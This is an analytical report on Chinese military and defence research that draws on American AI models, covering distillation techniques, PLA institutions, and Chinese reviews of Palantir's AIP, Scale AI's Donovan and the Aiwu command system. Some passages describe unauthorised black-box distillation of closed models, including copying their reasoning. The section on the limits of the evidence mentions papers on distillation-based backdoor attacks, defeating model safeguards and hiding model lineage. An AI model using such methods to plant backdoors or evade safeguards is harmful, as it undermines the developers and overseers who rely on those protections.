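# How Chinese defence institutions use American frontier AI models: as a source of technical knowledge and as a way to catch up

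## The claim, the institutions and the technique of distillation

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at Chinese military universities, arms companies and allied institutions published papers that use American artificial intelligence. Most of the American systems are large language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT series, which powers ChatGPT, are all large language models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

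On 31 July 2026 the news agency Reuters published a review of more than 80 such Chinese papers and patents. Reuters concluded that China's defence institutions see the leading American models both as a source of technical insight and as a way to close the gap with American rivals. The review draws partly on an analysis of over 60 papers by Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. Reuters added about two dozen cases.

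A day earlier, Cheung (2026) had set out the argument at length in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. According to Cheung, some of the Chinese research targets the step-by-step reasoning of Western models, which is among the most expensive abilities to build. Many of the researchers have ties to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), or to the arms industry and the state academies. Some developers intend to use the resulting models for surveillance, public security and cyber operations. Cheung concludes that the role of copying in China's AI progress is "not decisive, but it is problematic".

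The reporters inferred the twofold view from research papers, and neither Beijing nor the PLA has declared it as policy. A research paper shows what the engineers who wrote it did and gives their stated reasons, usually in the opening paragraphs. It does not show what military leaders think or whether the military ever used the result. The opening paragraphs are also partly meant to persuade editors and funders, in China as elsewhere.

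The two halves of the conclusion need different evidence. American models are a source of insight if Chinese military engineers study them, or study how the American military uses them. To show that the models also help close a gap, there must be evidence that some Chinese system is materially better than it would have been without them.

### The institutions behind the papers

A Chinese research paper lists its authors' employers under the title, but a foreign reader can easily misread these affiliations. A state arms company may be listed as a numbered "research institute" and a missile unit as a five-digit number. A university with an ordinary name may have worked on weapons for decades.

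The Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing is the PLA's leading research body. It was founded in 1958 and had about 500 researchers in 2002. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *China Defence Universities Tracker*, the Academy leads and coordinates military science across the armed forces. It works on strategy, doctrine and new technology. A paper from the Academy therefore comes from near the top of the PLA, although two or three researchers writing in a journal do not speak for the high command.

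The PLA also runs its own universities. Cheung's study includes the Army Engineering University, the Air Force Engineering University and the PLA Information Engineering University. The University of Marburg's *Major Expansion of ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker* (2025) reports that the tracker covered 50 PLA institutions, 100 civilian universities and 12 state-owned arms conglomerates before its expansion in August 2025.

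Other authors sign only with a number, such as "Unit 96941". This is a cover designator, a five-digit number that replaces a unit's real name. For example, Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in April 2025* (2025) identifies 32145 as the 161st Air Assault Brigade, part of the 83rd Group Army. The PLA assigns the numbers in blocks, so a number gives a clue to the parent service. Cheung notes that all numbers beginning with 96 belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

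Other unit numbers indicate the service less reliably. Numbers beginning with 32 belong to both the air assault brigade and Unit 32081, a reconnaissance base of the PLA's cyber arm that appears in the Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force*. The space arm generally uses numbers from 32011 to 32045, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Military Aerospace Force*. Even when the service is known, the unit's function may not be. A Rocket Force number on a paper about software may belong to a programming office, a test range or a school.

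The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary internal security force under the same military command as the PLA, and it has its own engineering university. One of its counterterrorism laboratories worked with Xidian University in Xi'an on a study that used an OpenAI model to help train a small model.

The state arms companies include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms. China North Industries Group (NORINCO) is best known for tanks and artillery, and Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) for military aircraft. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. CETC bid for 155 and won 90, more than any other state company. NORINCO and AVIC each won at least 26.

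CETC consists of dozens of semi-independent research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, which is why the labels are confusing. The "30th Research Institute", for instance, sounds like a public laboratory but belongs to an arms company. Such institutes, across all the state companies, won 121 of the contracts, worth $132.9 million.

Universities are the hardest to place. Seven of them, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, work so closely with the arms industry that nobody treats them as ordinary civilian schools:

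- Northwestern Polytechnical University
- Harbin Engineering University
- Harbin Institute of Technology
- Beijing Institute of Technology
- Beihang University
- Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics
- Nanjing University of Science and Technology

They answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and together they won 114 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues counted. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large civilian research organisation, won another 92 through its institutes and affiliates.

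McFaul and colleagues define civilian universities as those that answer to the Ministry of Education, a province or city, or another agency outside the security services. These universities also take military work. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* reports that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 AI-related defence contracts in two years, including jobs on drone swarms and on tracking fast-moving targets. Some universities outside the seven also have historical ties to weapons work. North University of China, where researchers used Claude to help train a text classifier, has its roots in the ordnance industry.

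The policy behind this mixing is military-civil fusion, the sharing of technology, people and funds between civilian and defence institutions. Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods in 1978. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence planning to let the PLA draw on the whole economy. Beijing has used the term less in public in recent years, though its goals seem unchanged.

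Cheung writes that the policy "dissolves the boundary" between civilian laboratories and the defence establishment, which would make a civilian address on a paper less informative. The contract data support a weaker claim. Of the 338 organisations that won two or more contracts, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, so outsiders do win contracts. But 25 of the 1,560 winners took 23 percent of all the contracts, and the average contract was worth about $747,000 for a state company, against about $161,000 for a university or research institute. McFaul and colleagues also do not attribute the trend to the policy, because its effect is unclear.

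Chinese civilian and military research still seem to be separate, though with many links between them. If there were no separation, every Chinese paper on AI would count as defence research, and an author's affiliation would carry no information. It seems more sensible to check whether each civilian paper has a military co-author, a military sponsor or a stated military use.

### How distillation works

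Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually larger model (the teacher). According to *KDFP* (2026), a paper on the method, Bucilua and colleagues introduced the technique in 2006, when they used a large model to generate artificial data and trained a smaller model on it.

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, by three Google researchers (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) who wanted to get accurate but cumbersome systems into everyday products. The best predictions often came from averaging many separate networks, but running ten networks every time somebody speaks to a phone takes a lot of computing power.

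Their main observation is that the relative probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain much of what it has learned about which things resemble each other. A network that classifies pictures assigns a probability to every label it knows. For a picture of a BMW, the probability of "garbage truck" will be tiny, but still many times larger than that of "carrot", and the plain label "BMW" leaves this information out.

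The trouble is that the small probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training. Hinton and colleagues solved this with a setting called temperature. Inside the network each label first gets a raw score, the logit, written $z$. The following formula turns the logits into probabilities $q$:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. In ordinary use it equals 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even, without changing their order. Training then goes like this:

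1. Run an example through the teacher at a high temperature and record the probabilities, which Hinton and colleagues call soft targets.
2. Run the same example through the student at the same temperature.
3. Adjust the student's parameters so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.
4. Repeat over many examples, then set the student's temperature back to 1 for use.

Suppose, for example, that a teacher model has only three labels and assigns them logits of 10, 4 and 0 for a picture of a BMW.

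| Label | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.75% | 69.6% |
| Garbage truck | 4 | 0.25% | 21.0% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.4% |

Training corrects each of the student's logits in proportion to the difference between the student's probability for that label and the teacher's. If an untrained student gives each label a probability of one third, then at a temperature of 5 it has to raise "BMW" by 36 percentage points, lower "garbage truck" by 12 and lower "carrot" by 24. Training therefore lowers the logit for "carrot" about twice as much as the one for "garbage truck", and the student learns from a single picture that a BMW is more like a truck than a vegetable. If the target were only the label "BMW", training would push both wrong answers down by the same 33 points, and the student would not learn this difference.

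Where the right answers are available, developers usually add them as a second goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the combined formula for the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)}\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,P_{\text{student}}^{(1)}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student does on the correct label $y$ at the normal temperature. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and Hinton and colleagues got their best results by giving the correct labels much less weight than the soft targets. A high temperature shrinks the corrections from the soft targets by a factor of roughly $T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ restores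 them.

The method worked well in their tests. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the normal way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one setting, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits. In speech recognition, a single student kept more than 80 percent of the accuracy gained by averaging ten networks.

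All this requires access to the teacher's probabilities, and an outsider seldom has that. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent out their best models through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which a customer's program sends a question and gets back text. Most frontier models do not expose their logits, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. What remains is distillation from text alone, which researchers call black-box distillation. The developer collects questions, sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and trains the student on the pairs. *SODA* (2026), a paper on this kind of training, gives the standard objective:

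$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\theta(y^t \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y^t$ is the teacher's written answer, and $q_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, would write exactly that answer. Training raises this probability, word by word, averaged over all the stored pairs. A developer would use the same procedure with answers written by people.

Much of this information does not reach the customer, who would receive only the word "BMW" in the example above. Asking repeatedly would not help much, because at the normal temperature "garbage truck" would appear about once in 400 answers and "carrot" about once in 22,000.

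Still, a long answer contains far more information than a single label. Each word is an example of what the teacher model produces in that context, and a worked solution contains hundreds of these examples. This is why the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, is so attractive to anyone who wants to copy the model. A student model trained only on final answers has to find its own way to reach them, while the chain of thought gives it steps to imitate. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) lists several recent projects that train students on a teacher's reasoning to improve their own.

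Text alone has been enough for some well-known models. *KDFP* names Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chatbots from 2023, as successes of the approach. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, however, the student cannot get genuinely new knowledge this way or go beyond the teacher. A country that is behind may still find distillation worthwhile, though distillation alone would bring it closer to the leader but not past it.

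### Three practices that reports run together

News reports and official statements often use "distillation" for anything that involves an American model and a Chinese one. Used this way, the word covers at least three practices, which differ in what crosses the border and who could stop them.

The practice described above is learning from the outputs of a closed model, which the American company keeps on its own servers. The company can see the questions users send, close accounts and set terms of use. Cheung reports that OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models, and forbid national-security uses without the company's approval.

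Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the model owner's terms. American officials and Cheung prefer the term "adversarial distillation", which is broader and vaguer. Cheung's definition includes the breach of terms, the scale of the copying, the intention to undermine frontier models and the purpose of the finished student model. Intentions are hard to infer from a journal article, so authorisation is a more useful test. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, treats authorisation as the key distinction because distillation itself is a standard technique. An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, also calls distillation well established and often legitimate.

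Even authorisation can be hard to establish afterwards, because the terms that count are those in force when the researchers sent their questions. But Cheung cites OpenAI's current policies for a Chinese paper from 2024.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model does not require distillation, because the developer starts with the whole trained model. Some companies, including Meta, publish a model's trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download. A developer can then train the model further on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as military reports. Once the model has been downloaded, its maker cannot see the questions put to it or cut off access by closing an account. The maker can attach conditions to the licence, but cannot disable the model if someone breaks them. Recorded Future (2025), a company that sells intelligence on security threats, estimated that the foreign models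 the PLA had used for intelligence work very likely included ones from Meta and OpenAI.

Compression means shrinking a model that a developer already has so that it runs on weak hardware. Distillation is one way to do this; others are storing the parameters with fewer digits or cutting out the parts that contribute least. Compression was the original purpose of distillation, and Hinton and colleagues used the term only in that sense, according to *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), an early thesis on the subject. The teacher and student models belonged to the same company.

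Much Chinese defence research on distillation is of this kind. Engineers want a model to run on a drone or inside a camera without a link to a data centre (edge deployment). CETC's smart-city institute, for example, distilled large security models to fit the processors of street cameras. Most of the public-security work that Cheung found appears to start from Chinese teacher models. Some of those teachers may themselves draw on American models, but that claim needs separate evidence. The word "distillation" in a Chinese title is therefore weak evidence of reliance on American models unless the teacher model is known.

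A single project can also combine these practices. A team may buy text from a closed American model, use it to fine-tune an open-weight one, and choose a small student model from the start because the product has to run on a cheap computer.

American export controls make all these methods more attractive, because each takes less computing power than training a large model from scratch. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and on 16 November 2026 it issued a rule against access to them through data centres in third countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face additional licensing requirements.

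### Limits of the evidence

Both reviews cover only open literature, so they miss secret work, which presumably includes the most useful military applications. The contract data have the same gap, and McFaul and colleagues warn that their count almost certainly understates what the PLA buys.

The papers also appear one to two years after the work they describe, by Cheung's estimate for Chinese academic and military journals. Those published from 2024 to 2026 therefore describe experiments with the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. Cheung concludes that they show a lower bound on China's present abilities.

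That seems right about what Chinese researchers have attempted. What they have achieved is less clear, since a paper can report success on a narrow test and lead to nothing further. Cheung also argues that Chinese institutions have good reason to keep quiet about copying, because admitting it would embarrass a government that preaches self-reliance. This is plausible, but their silence doesn't show that they are copying, since they would also be silent if the PLA had lost interest in American models and moved on to Chinese ones.

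Cheung looked specifically for papers on distillation and gives no figure for how much the same institutions published on AI in those years. The 60-odd papers therefore cannot show whether the practice is common or rare among them.

Notes 9, 10 and 13 in Cheung's study appear to have been swapped. Cheung cites note 13 for the classifier from North University of China, which used Claude, but that note lists a paper about visual models in military command systems. The title that fits, "Low-resource text new strategy classification in hardware-limited environments", is in note 10. Cheung also credits the classifier to Jiang Biyi and colleagues, while the paper with that title is by Yin Zhaoyu, Song Wen'ai and Liu Honghao. Several publication years also differ between the text and the notes. These errors don't undermine the argument, but they make the title the only safe way to match a claim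 with a paper.

A more serious doubt is whether the papers are relevant. Cheung treats one paper, "A Knowledge Distillation-Based Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning", as evidence of concealment. In federated learning, many parties train one model together without pooling their data, and a backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone plants in a model. Another paper, "Black-box attack method based on improved knowledge distillation", comes partly from the Air Force Engineering University. Judging by the titles, both papers use distillation to attack AI systems, and neither seems to concern copying American language models.

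Other papers in the study deal with defeating the safeguards of AI models or hiding that one model derives from another. They show that military researchers are interested in these subjects, but not that anyone has used these methods against an American company. The figure of more than 80 is therefore a count of documents on related subjects, and there are fewer cases in which a Chinese defence institution demonstrably took something from a named American model.

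## A Chinese review of American military AI platforms

Chinese military engineers can learn from American AI without copying it, by studying how American forces use it. Gao, Shen and colleagues at the People's Armed Police engineering university in Xi'an did this in *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (2024). They compared two American products, Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan, with two Chinese systems, one of which they had built.

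Gao and colleagues compared the platforms using public information. Their review did not involve using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train Chinese systems, the practice described first in the Reuters story *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026).

Their article appeared in October 2024 in the journal of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of the Seven Sons. The National Social Science Fund and the People's Armed Police paid for the work. The final revision dates from June 2024, so the article covers the American platforms of 2023 and early 2024.

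The opening pages survey the technology, and much of the research they describe is American. They start with the Transformer, the network design that Google published in 2017 and that most language models use. One table matches published methods with military tasks, listing Meta's Llama under building a military model, OpenAI's InstructGPT under fine-tuning one, and GPT-3 under prompting one. American laboratories published this research openly, so gaining this technical insight required no access to the models themselves.

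The larger aim is what the PLA calls intelligentized warfare, in which AI shapes command, intelligence and weapons. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes three overlapping phases of Chinese military modernisation: mechanization, informatization (using information technology for command and precise strikes) and intelligentization. Xi Jinping urged the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization, but as of 2024 it had published no official account of how it would fight an intelligentized war. Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

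Gao and colleagues give more concrete examples. In their main combat scenario, Chinese forces keep the intervention forces of a "strong enemy", which in PLA writing usually means the United States, out of a chosen area. A large model would analyse the intelligence, identify the area to close off, draft a plan and suggest where to send forces. Afterwards it would store the lessons for the next operation. They also discuss flooding the internet with generated text to steer public opinion. Their other scenario is earthquake relief, a regular duty of the People's Armed Police.

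### Palantir's AIP

Palantir, an American data-analysis company, released its Artificial Intelligence Platform for defence (AIP) in April 2023. Gao and colleagues describe it as an operating system for AI that works by connecting information systems the military already has. Models such as GPT-4 and BERT, an older language model from Google, run inside a controlled network. The platform has three layers:

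- The data layer holds information on soldiers, units and equipment, and controls who can see it.
- The control layer lets administrators manage the models, user identities, computing resources and outside applications.
- The interaction layer is what an officer sees. It has a chat window on the left and a view of the battlefield on the right, and the officer can send plans from it to others in the chain of command.

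The review then works through an example:

1. AIP warns an officer that enemy forces are gathering nearby.
2. The officer asks for more intelligence and for the enemy's likely formation, and the platform generates an estimate.
3. The officer sends a drone to look. The drone, an American MQ-9, finds a T-80, a Soviet-designed tank.
4. The officer asks how to respond. AIP proposes three courses of action: an attack by F-16 aircraft, by long-range artillery or with Javelin anti-tank missiles.
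5. AIP automatically sends the three options up the chain of command for a decision.

The language model only interprets the officer's questions and drafts the options. The positions of the drone, the aircraft and the artillery have to come from the data layer, so a perfect copy of GPT-4 would not give the Chinese military an AIP. Gao and colleagues seem to agree, since they call the integration of information systems the platform's core idea.

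The review also praises features that have little to do with the quality of the model. AIP can run on classified networks and on small devices near the front, give different users different permissions, and record what they do. It might also check that nearby troops have enough ammunition before a mission and jam enemy systems automatically, though the review considers this ability still immature.

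The example reads like a sales demonstration, with one tank, no failed steps and no jamming of the drone. The review gives no error rates or response times, and nothing in it suggests that its authors ran the software. The review is better evidence of what Chinese researchers found attractive in AIP than of how well AIP works.

### Scale AI's Donovan

Scale AI, an American company known for preparing training data, released Donovan in May 2023. Donovan helps intelligence analysts and combat staff understand a situation and proposes courses of action. According to Gao and colleagues, it can use models including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

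Donovan's lowest layer takes in whatever data the user has authorised, including e-mails, slides, PDF files, intelligence reports and satellite images. A management layer adjusts the models, checks access rights and monitors users. In the action layer, staff ask the model questions and receive maps, reports and draft orders, including orders for aircraft. Donovan can also cite the documents behind an answer, so an analyst can check whether the model made something up.

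The review lists two military uses of Donovan. In May 2023 the US Army's "18th Airborne Division" had the platform on its encrypted network to speed up planning and understanding of the battlefield. In July 2023 the US Air Force used it to supply target information and support strikes in the sixth Global Information Dominance Experiment, an exercise in sharing data for command.

The US Army has no 18th Airborne Division. The unit is the XVIII Airborne Corps, which commands several divisions. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after Donovan, so Scale AI must have added it later. These small slips suggest that the review was based on second-hand reports.

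### How mature the platforms were

Gao and colleagues also assess each platform's stage of development. They cover their own system Aiwu as well as Tianji, a defence model from the Chinese company Yuanting Technology.

| Platform | Models inside | Main uses | Stage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIP (US) | GPT-4, BERT and others | Drafting courses of action | Not yet mature |
| Donovan (US) | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and others | Understanding the situation, answers with sources | Partly in use |
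| Aiwu (China) | GLM-6B | Command | Concept development and pilot use |
| Tianji (China) | ChatGLM, Llama, BLOOM | Intelligence analysis, simulation | Announced only |

The review does not explain how these verdicts were reached. Donovan probably rates higher because the reviewers could name a unit and an exercise that had used it. With Aiwu, they were judging their own work. More generally, the review says that foreign research on military large models is still at the trial stage and that there is little public evidence of what the systems can do.

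Tianji is the review's most direct evidence of American technology in a Chinese defence product. Its makers trained it on military terms, regulations and records of exercises, but Gao and colleagues note that it is essentially a set of existing models, including Llama, adapted to military use. Meta's models were therefore in both an American military product and a Chinese one. Tianji had still only been announced, so access to Llama had not been enough to get the product to troops.

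### The Aiwu system

In August 2023, only four months after the release of AIP, the Xi'an laboratory presented Aiwu at a Chinese competition for defence uses of large models. Aiwu won first place in both categories. The team may have borrowed from the American platforms, but it names no feature it took from them. The similar layers are weak evidence of borrowing, because most command software has a data store at the bottom and a screen at the top.

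*Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. A commander speaks to a virtual staff officer, and speech-recognition software turns the order into text. The large model picks out the task, the people and the place, and the commander confirms them. The model then divides the task into parts and passes each to a small specialised model, such as one that plans routes. The large model uses the results to write a plan.

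Gao and colleagues recommend this arrangement, a large model directing small ones, for military AI in general. They argue that large models understand language well but cannot plan complex operations or allocate military resources by themselves, and that nobody can fully explain the models' answers. A small model trained for one job is easier to fit to a military procedure. But a mistake by the large model at the start, such as a wrong place name, would carry through to every small model, which is presumably why the commander has to confirm the details.

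To choose a large model, Cui and colleagues simulated an isolated military network with two Nvidia V100S graphics cards, each with 32 gigabytes of memory. They installed one American model, Meta's LLaMA-7B, and two Chinese models, GLM-6B and its successor GLM3-6B, on these cards. For comparison, they tried three larger Chinese models over the internet.

All six models identified military names and terms well enough to be usable and drafted plans that a commander could consult. The only specific complaint about LLaMA's plans was that their Chinese was weak. The paper gives no numerical scores, so readers cannot tell how close the models were in performance.

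Cui and colleagues chose GLM-6B. They write that Chinese made up only a small part of LLaMA's training text, and conclude that the LLaMA series is a typical example of models that are not "self-controlled", the usual Chinese term for technology free of foreign control. This conclusion does not follow, because weak Chinese is a technical fault that further training could reduce, and LLaMA's foreign ownership would remain a problem for them even if its Chinese were perfect. They also ran GLM-6B on American graphics cards, which are themselves foreign technology.

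Working offline meant using a much smaller model. GLM-6B has about six billion parameters, compared with 130 billion for the online model GLM-4. Cui and colleagues admit that the small model has a weak memory and that leading questions can easily mislead it. But the online services often gave different answers to the same question, and direct military questions could trigger an error message about unsafe or sensitive content.

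The team tested Aiwu on an imaginary earthquake, using public information and military data with the sensitive details removed. Aiwu had to find nearby rescue forces, plan their route and write a marching plan. Cui and colleagues report that it did so and roughly met their expectations. They do not say how long Aiwu took, how many errors its plan contained or how the plan compared with one by a human staff officer. They admit that their training data was scarce and of poor quality. The test shows that the parts of the system can work together, but it does not show that Aiwu would help in a war.

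The laboratory did more than observe American AI. Shen Jianan is an author of both the review and the Aiwu paper, and Cheung lists the same name as an author on the Xidian study, which used an OpenAI model to help train a small one. The Xidian study and the Aiwu paper appeared in the same journal issue. Distillation is compatible with an isolated military network because it requires the American model only during training. After that, the network needs only the student model.

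### Which obstacles an American model could remove

Gao and colleagues name three main obstacles to military use of large models: a lack of good military text, no agreed tests, and security, which they say includes hallucination (the tendency of models to produce confident but false statements).

Developers need enormous amounts of text to train a language model. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are short pieces of text. Military text is secret, comes in many formats and sits on separate networks, and only specialists can label it. Gao and colleagues suggest adding model-written synthetic data and letting the model look up documents before it answers.

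An American model could help with the synthetic data by writing thousands of reports in a military style or rewording the few real examples that a team has. But it was presumably not trained on the PLA's internal orders or exercise records, so it cannot supply what they contain. Anyone who asked Claude or GPT to reword a secret document would also be sending it to an American company. A downloaded model such as Llama avoids this danger but writes less well.

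No model can solve the lack of tests. Public benchmarks measure general ability, but the review says civilian models "don't understand military language". It calls for several rounds of testing in which military experts judge the answers and assess the risks. An American model could help mark the answers, but Chinese officers would first have to agree on what a good answer is.

Secrecy rules out closed American models almost completely. The review calls for private deployment, with the whole model installed on a network that has no physical connection to the outside. OpenAI and Anthropic do not let customers do this with their best models. Llama would meet the requirement, but the Aiwu team objected to its origin. Neither paper explains what Meta could do to a copy running on an isolated Chinese computer, though the team may have feared a hidden flaw. Gao and colleagues also worry about the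 values that models pick up from public civilian text, a concern that applies to Chinese models too.

A better model would probably help most with hallucination, since stronger models tend to make fewer elementary mistakes. But a military unit cannot install the strongest American models. One way round this is to distil them, which means training another model on their answers. This gives a Chinese laboratory a practical reason to distil American models even if it does not intend to use an American product.

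### What PLA writers say about the gap

Chinese military writers took an interest in ChatGPT soon after its release. The review cites Shen Bilong's article on the military uses of large models, published on 11 April 2023 in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the armed forces. *Artificial Eyes*, a Recorded Future study of Chinese military intelligence (Haver 2025), summarises two other articles from around the same time. Hu Xiaofeng wrote in March that ChatGPT could greatly improve commanders' decisions by processing large amounts of battlefield information. In April, Mao Weihao suggested that it could search the internet for valuable intelligence in peacetime and combine battlefield reports in war.

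These writers may have meant either ChatGPT itself or any similar program. The second seems more likely, because an officer who typed battlefield intelligence into ChatGPT would be giving it to an American company. By August 2024 PLA Daily was also printing doubts about large models. Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing compared them to encyclopedias, which can only draw on what they already contain and cannot replace fresh intelligence.

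Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences had earlier been cautious. In November 2023 a group from its information research centre called generative AI a double-edged sword. The group complained that there were no language models made for intelligence on defence technology, and not enough text to train them. It wanted to introduce the technology gradually and build better text collections and models. In February 2024 researchers from the same centre warned that adding programs like ChatGPT to command systems could have catastrophic consequences.

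In May 2024 Chen Ting, of the Academy's War Research Institute, published an article on how American forces were testing generative AI. It covered new organisations, policies, experiments, security measures and the problems the Americans had met. One example was a Pentagon programme that used AI to collect and analyse public information. Haver thinks such studies probably aim to copy good practice. That is a reasonable guess, though armed forces also study their rivals to defeat them.

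None of this states that China is behind. The broadest evidence that Chinese experts hold that view comes from Bresnick, who read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the arms industry wrote 16. Most of the writers believed that the United States was ahead. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy" compared with that of other powers, which Bresnick suspects is an exaggeration.

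Bresnick's method may make Chinese writers look more pessimistic than they are. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so he counted a recommendation to develop a technology as a sign that the author thought China lacked it. That inference is often right, but armies also want to improve what they already do well.

Cui and colleagues are more direct about the models themselves, writing in 2024 that Chinese large models were still far behind foreign ones in performance. Even so, they did not conclude that the PLA should use American models. They thought GLM-4 was better than GPT-4 at following instructions in Chinese, and they chose a Chinese model for Aiwu.

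The articles Bresnick read follow the same pattern. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that some military data exists only on paper. Others point out that China has not fought a war for more than four decades and so has little combat data. They propose recording data more carefully, learning from small samples, combining human knowledge with AI and working with Chinese companies. The vice chairman of an industry alliance wants the state to support Chinese manufacturers to address the problem of poor sensors. A few authors call for domestic chips.

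This is weak evidence about American language models, however, because ChatGPT appeared only in the last weeks of the period. The later papers are better evidence, and most of the remedies they propose are also domestic. Exceptions include ChatBIT, which researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences built on Llama. But the PLA's rapid adoption of DeepSeek's Chinese models from early 2025 fits the preference for domestic technology.

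Some of the resistance to American models is political. In June 2024, researchers at the People's Public Security University, a police institution outside the PLA, warned that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work and weaken the Communist Party's authority over it. Others object for practical reasons. A foreign supplier could cut off a model or an opponent could tamper with it, so an army that expects to fight the United States has good reason not to depend on an American company.

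Even so, published recommendations do not always match what laboratories use. An author in a Chinese military journal has good reason to recommend Chinese technology regardless. The Xi'an team, for example, rejected LLaMA for Aiwu during the same months that its laboratory was working with OpenAI's answers.

Chinese leaders and officers also see AI as a chance to get ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve", as a driver passes another car on a bend. The idea is that a change of technology reduces the leading competitor's advantage in older weapons. This is a reason to adopt AI quickly, but not a reason to choose any particular country's models.

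### Chinese commentary on American forces in 2026

In 2026 Chinese commentators began discussing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* reports that the Pentagon had blacklisted the company for refusing to let it use Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal warfare. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) describes a lively discussion.

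The official response was moral criticism. On 11 March Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered a question about reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI. According to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), Jiang said that people must keep control of all AI weapons and warned that the world of the film *The Terminator*, in which machines fight humans, could one day come true. His remarks were for a foreign audience and are little evidence of what the PLA is building.

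Jiang Tianjiao, a civilian scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, made a more technical objection. In an interview with Yang (2026), *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*, he argued that language models are not yet predictable, stable or secure enough for autonomous lethal weapons. He also feared that the American push to use them would start an arms race. If he is right about their reliability, a system copied from Claude would have the same weakness.

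PLA Daily has continued to study how the Americans use AI. In October 2026 it printed *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, a China Military Online article about Maven, another Palantir system. Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin report that the Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026. Maven combines data from all the services, identifies targets and suggests which weapons to use. Two years earlier, Gao and colleagues had thought that Palantir's AIP was still immature.

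Zhang and Li write that in the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Maven screened more than a thousand important targets and cut the time between detection and strike to minutes. They cite foreign media for its combat record, so this is not independent Chinese evidence. They also list its weaknesses, which would be at least as useful to an opponent of the United States as the praise. Jamming, city buildings and decoys make Maven less accurate, it stores many secrets in one place, and it can give commanders more information than they can absorb.

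A companion article in China Military Online, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系*, is by Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu of the PLA's National Defence University. They see the American military moving from separate algorithms to a combination of data platforms, large models and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). One of their examples is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon project that provides generative AI for intelligence analysis and paperwork. They also note that European armies want systems under their own control, and that France is testing a command system built on a French model.

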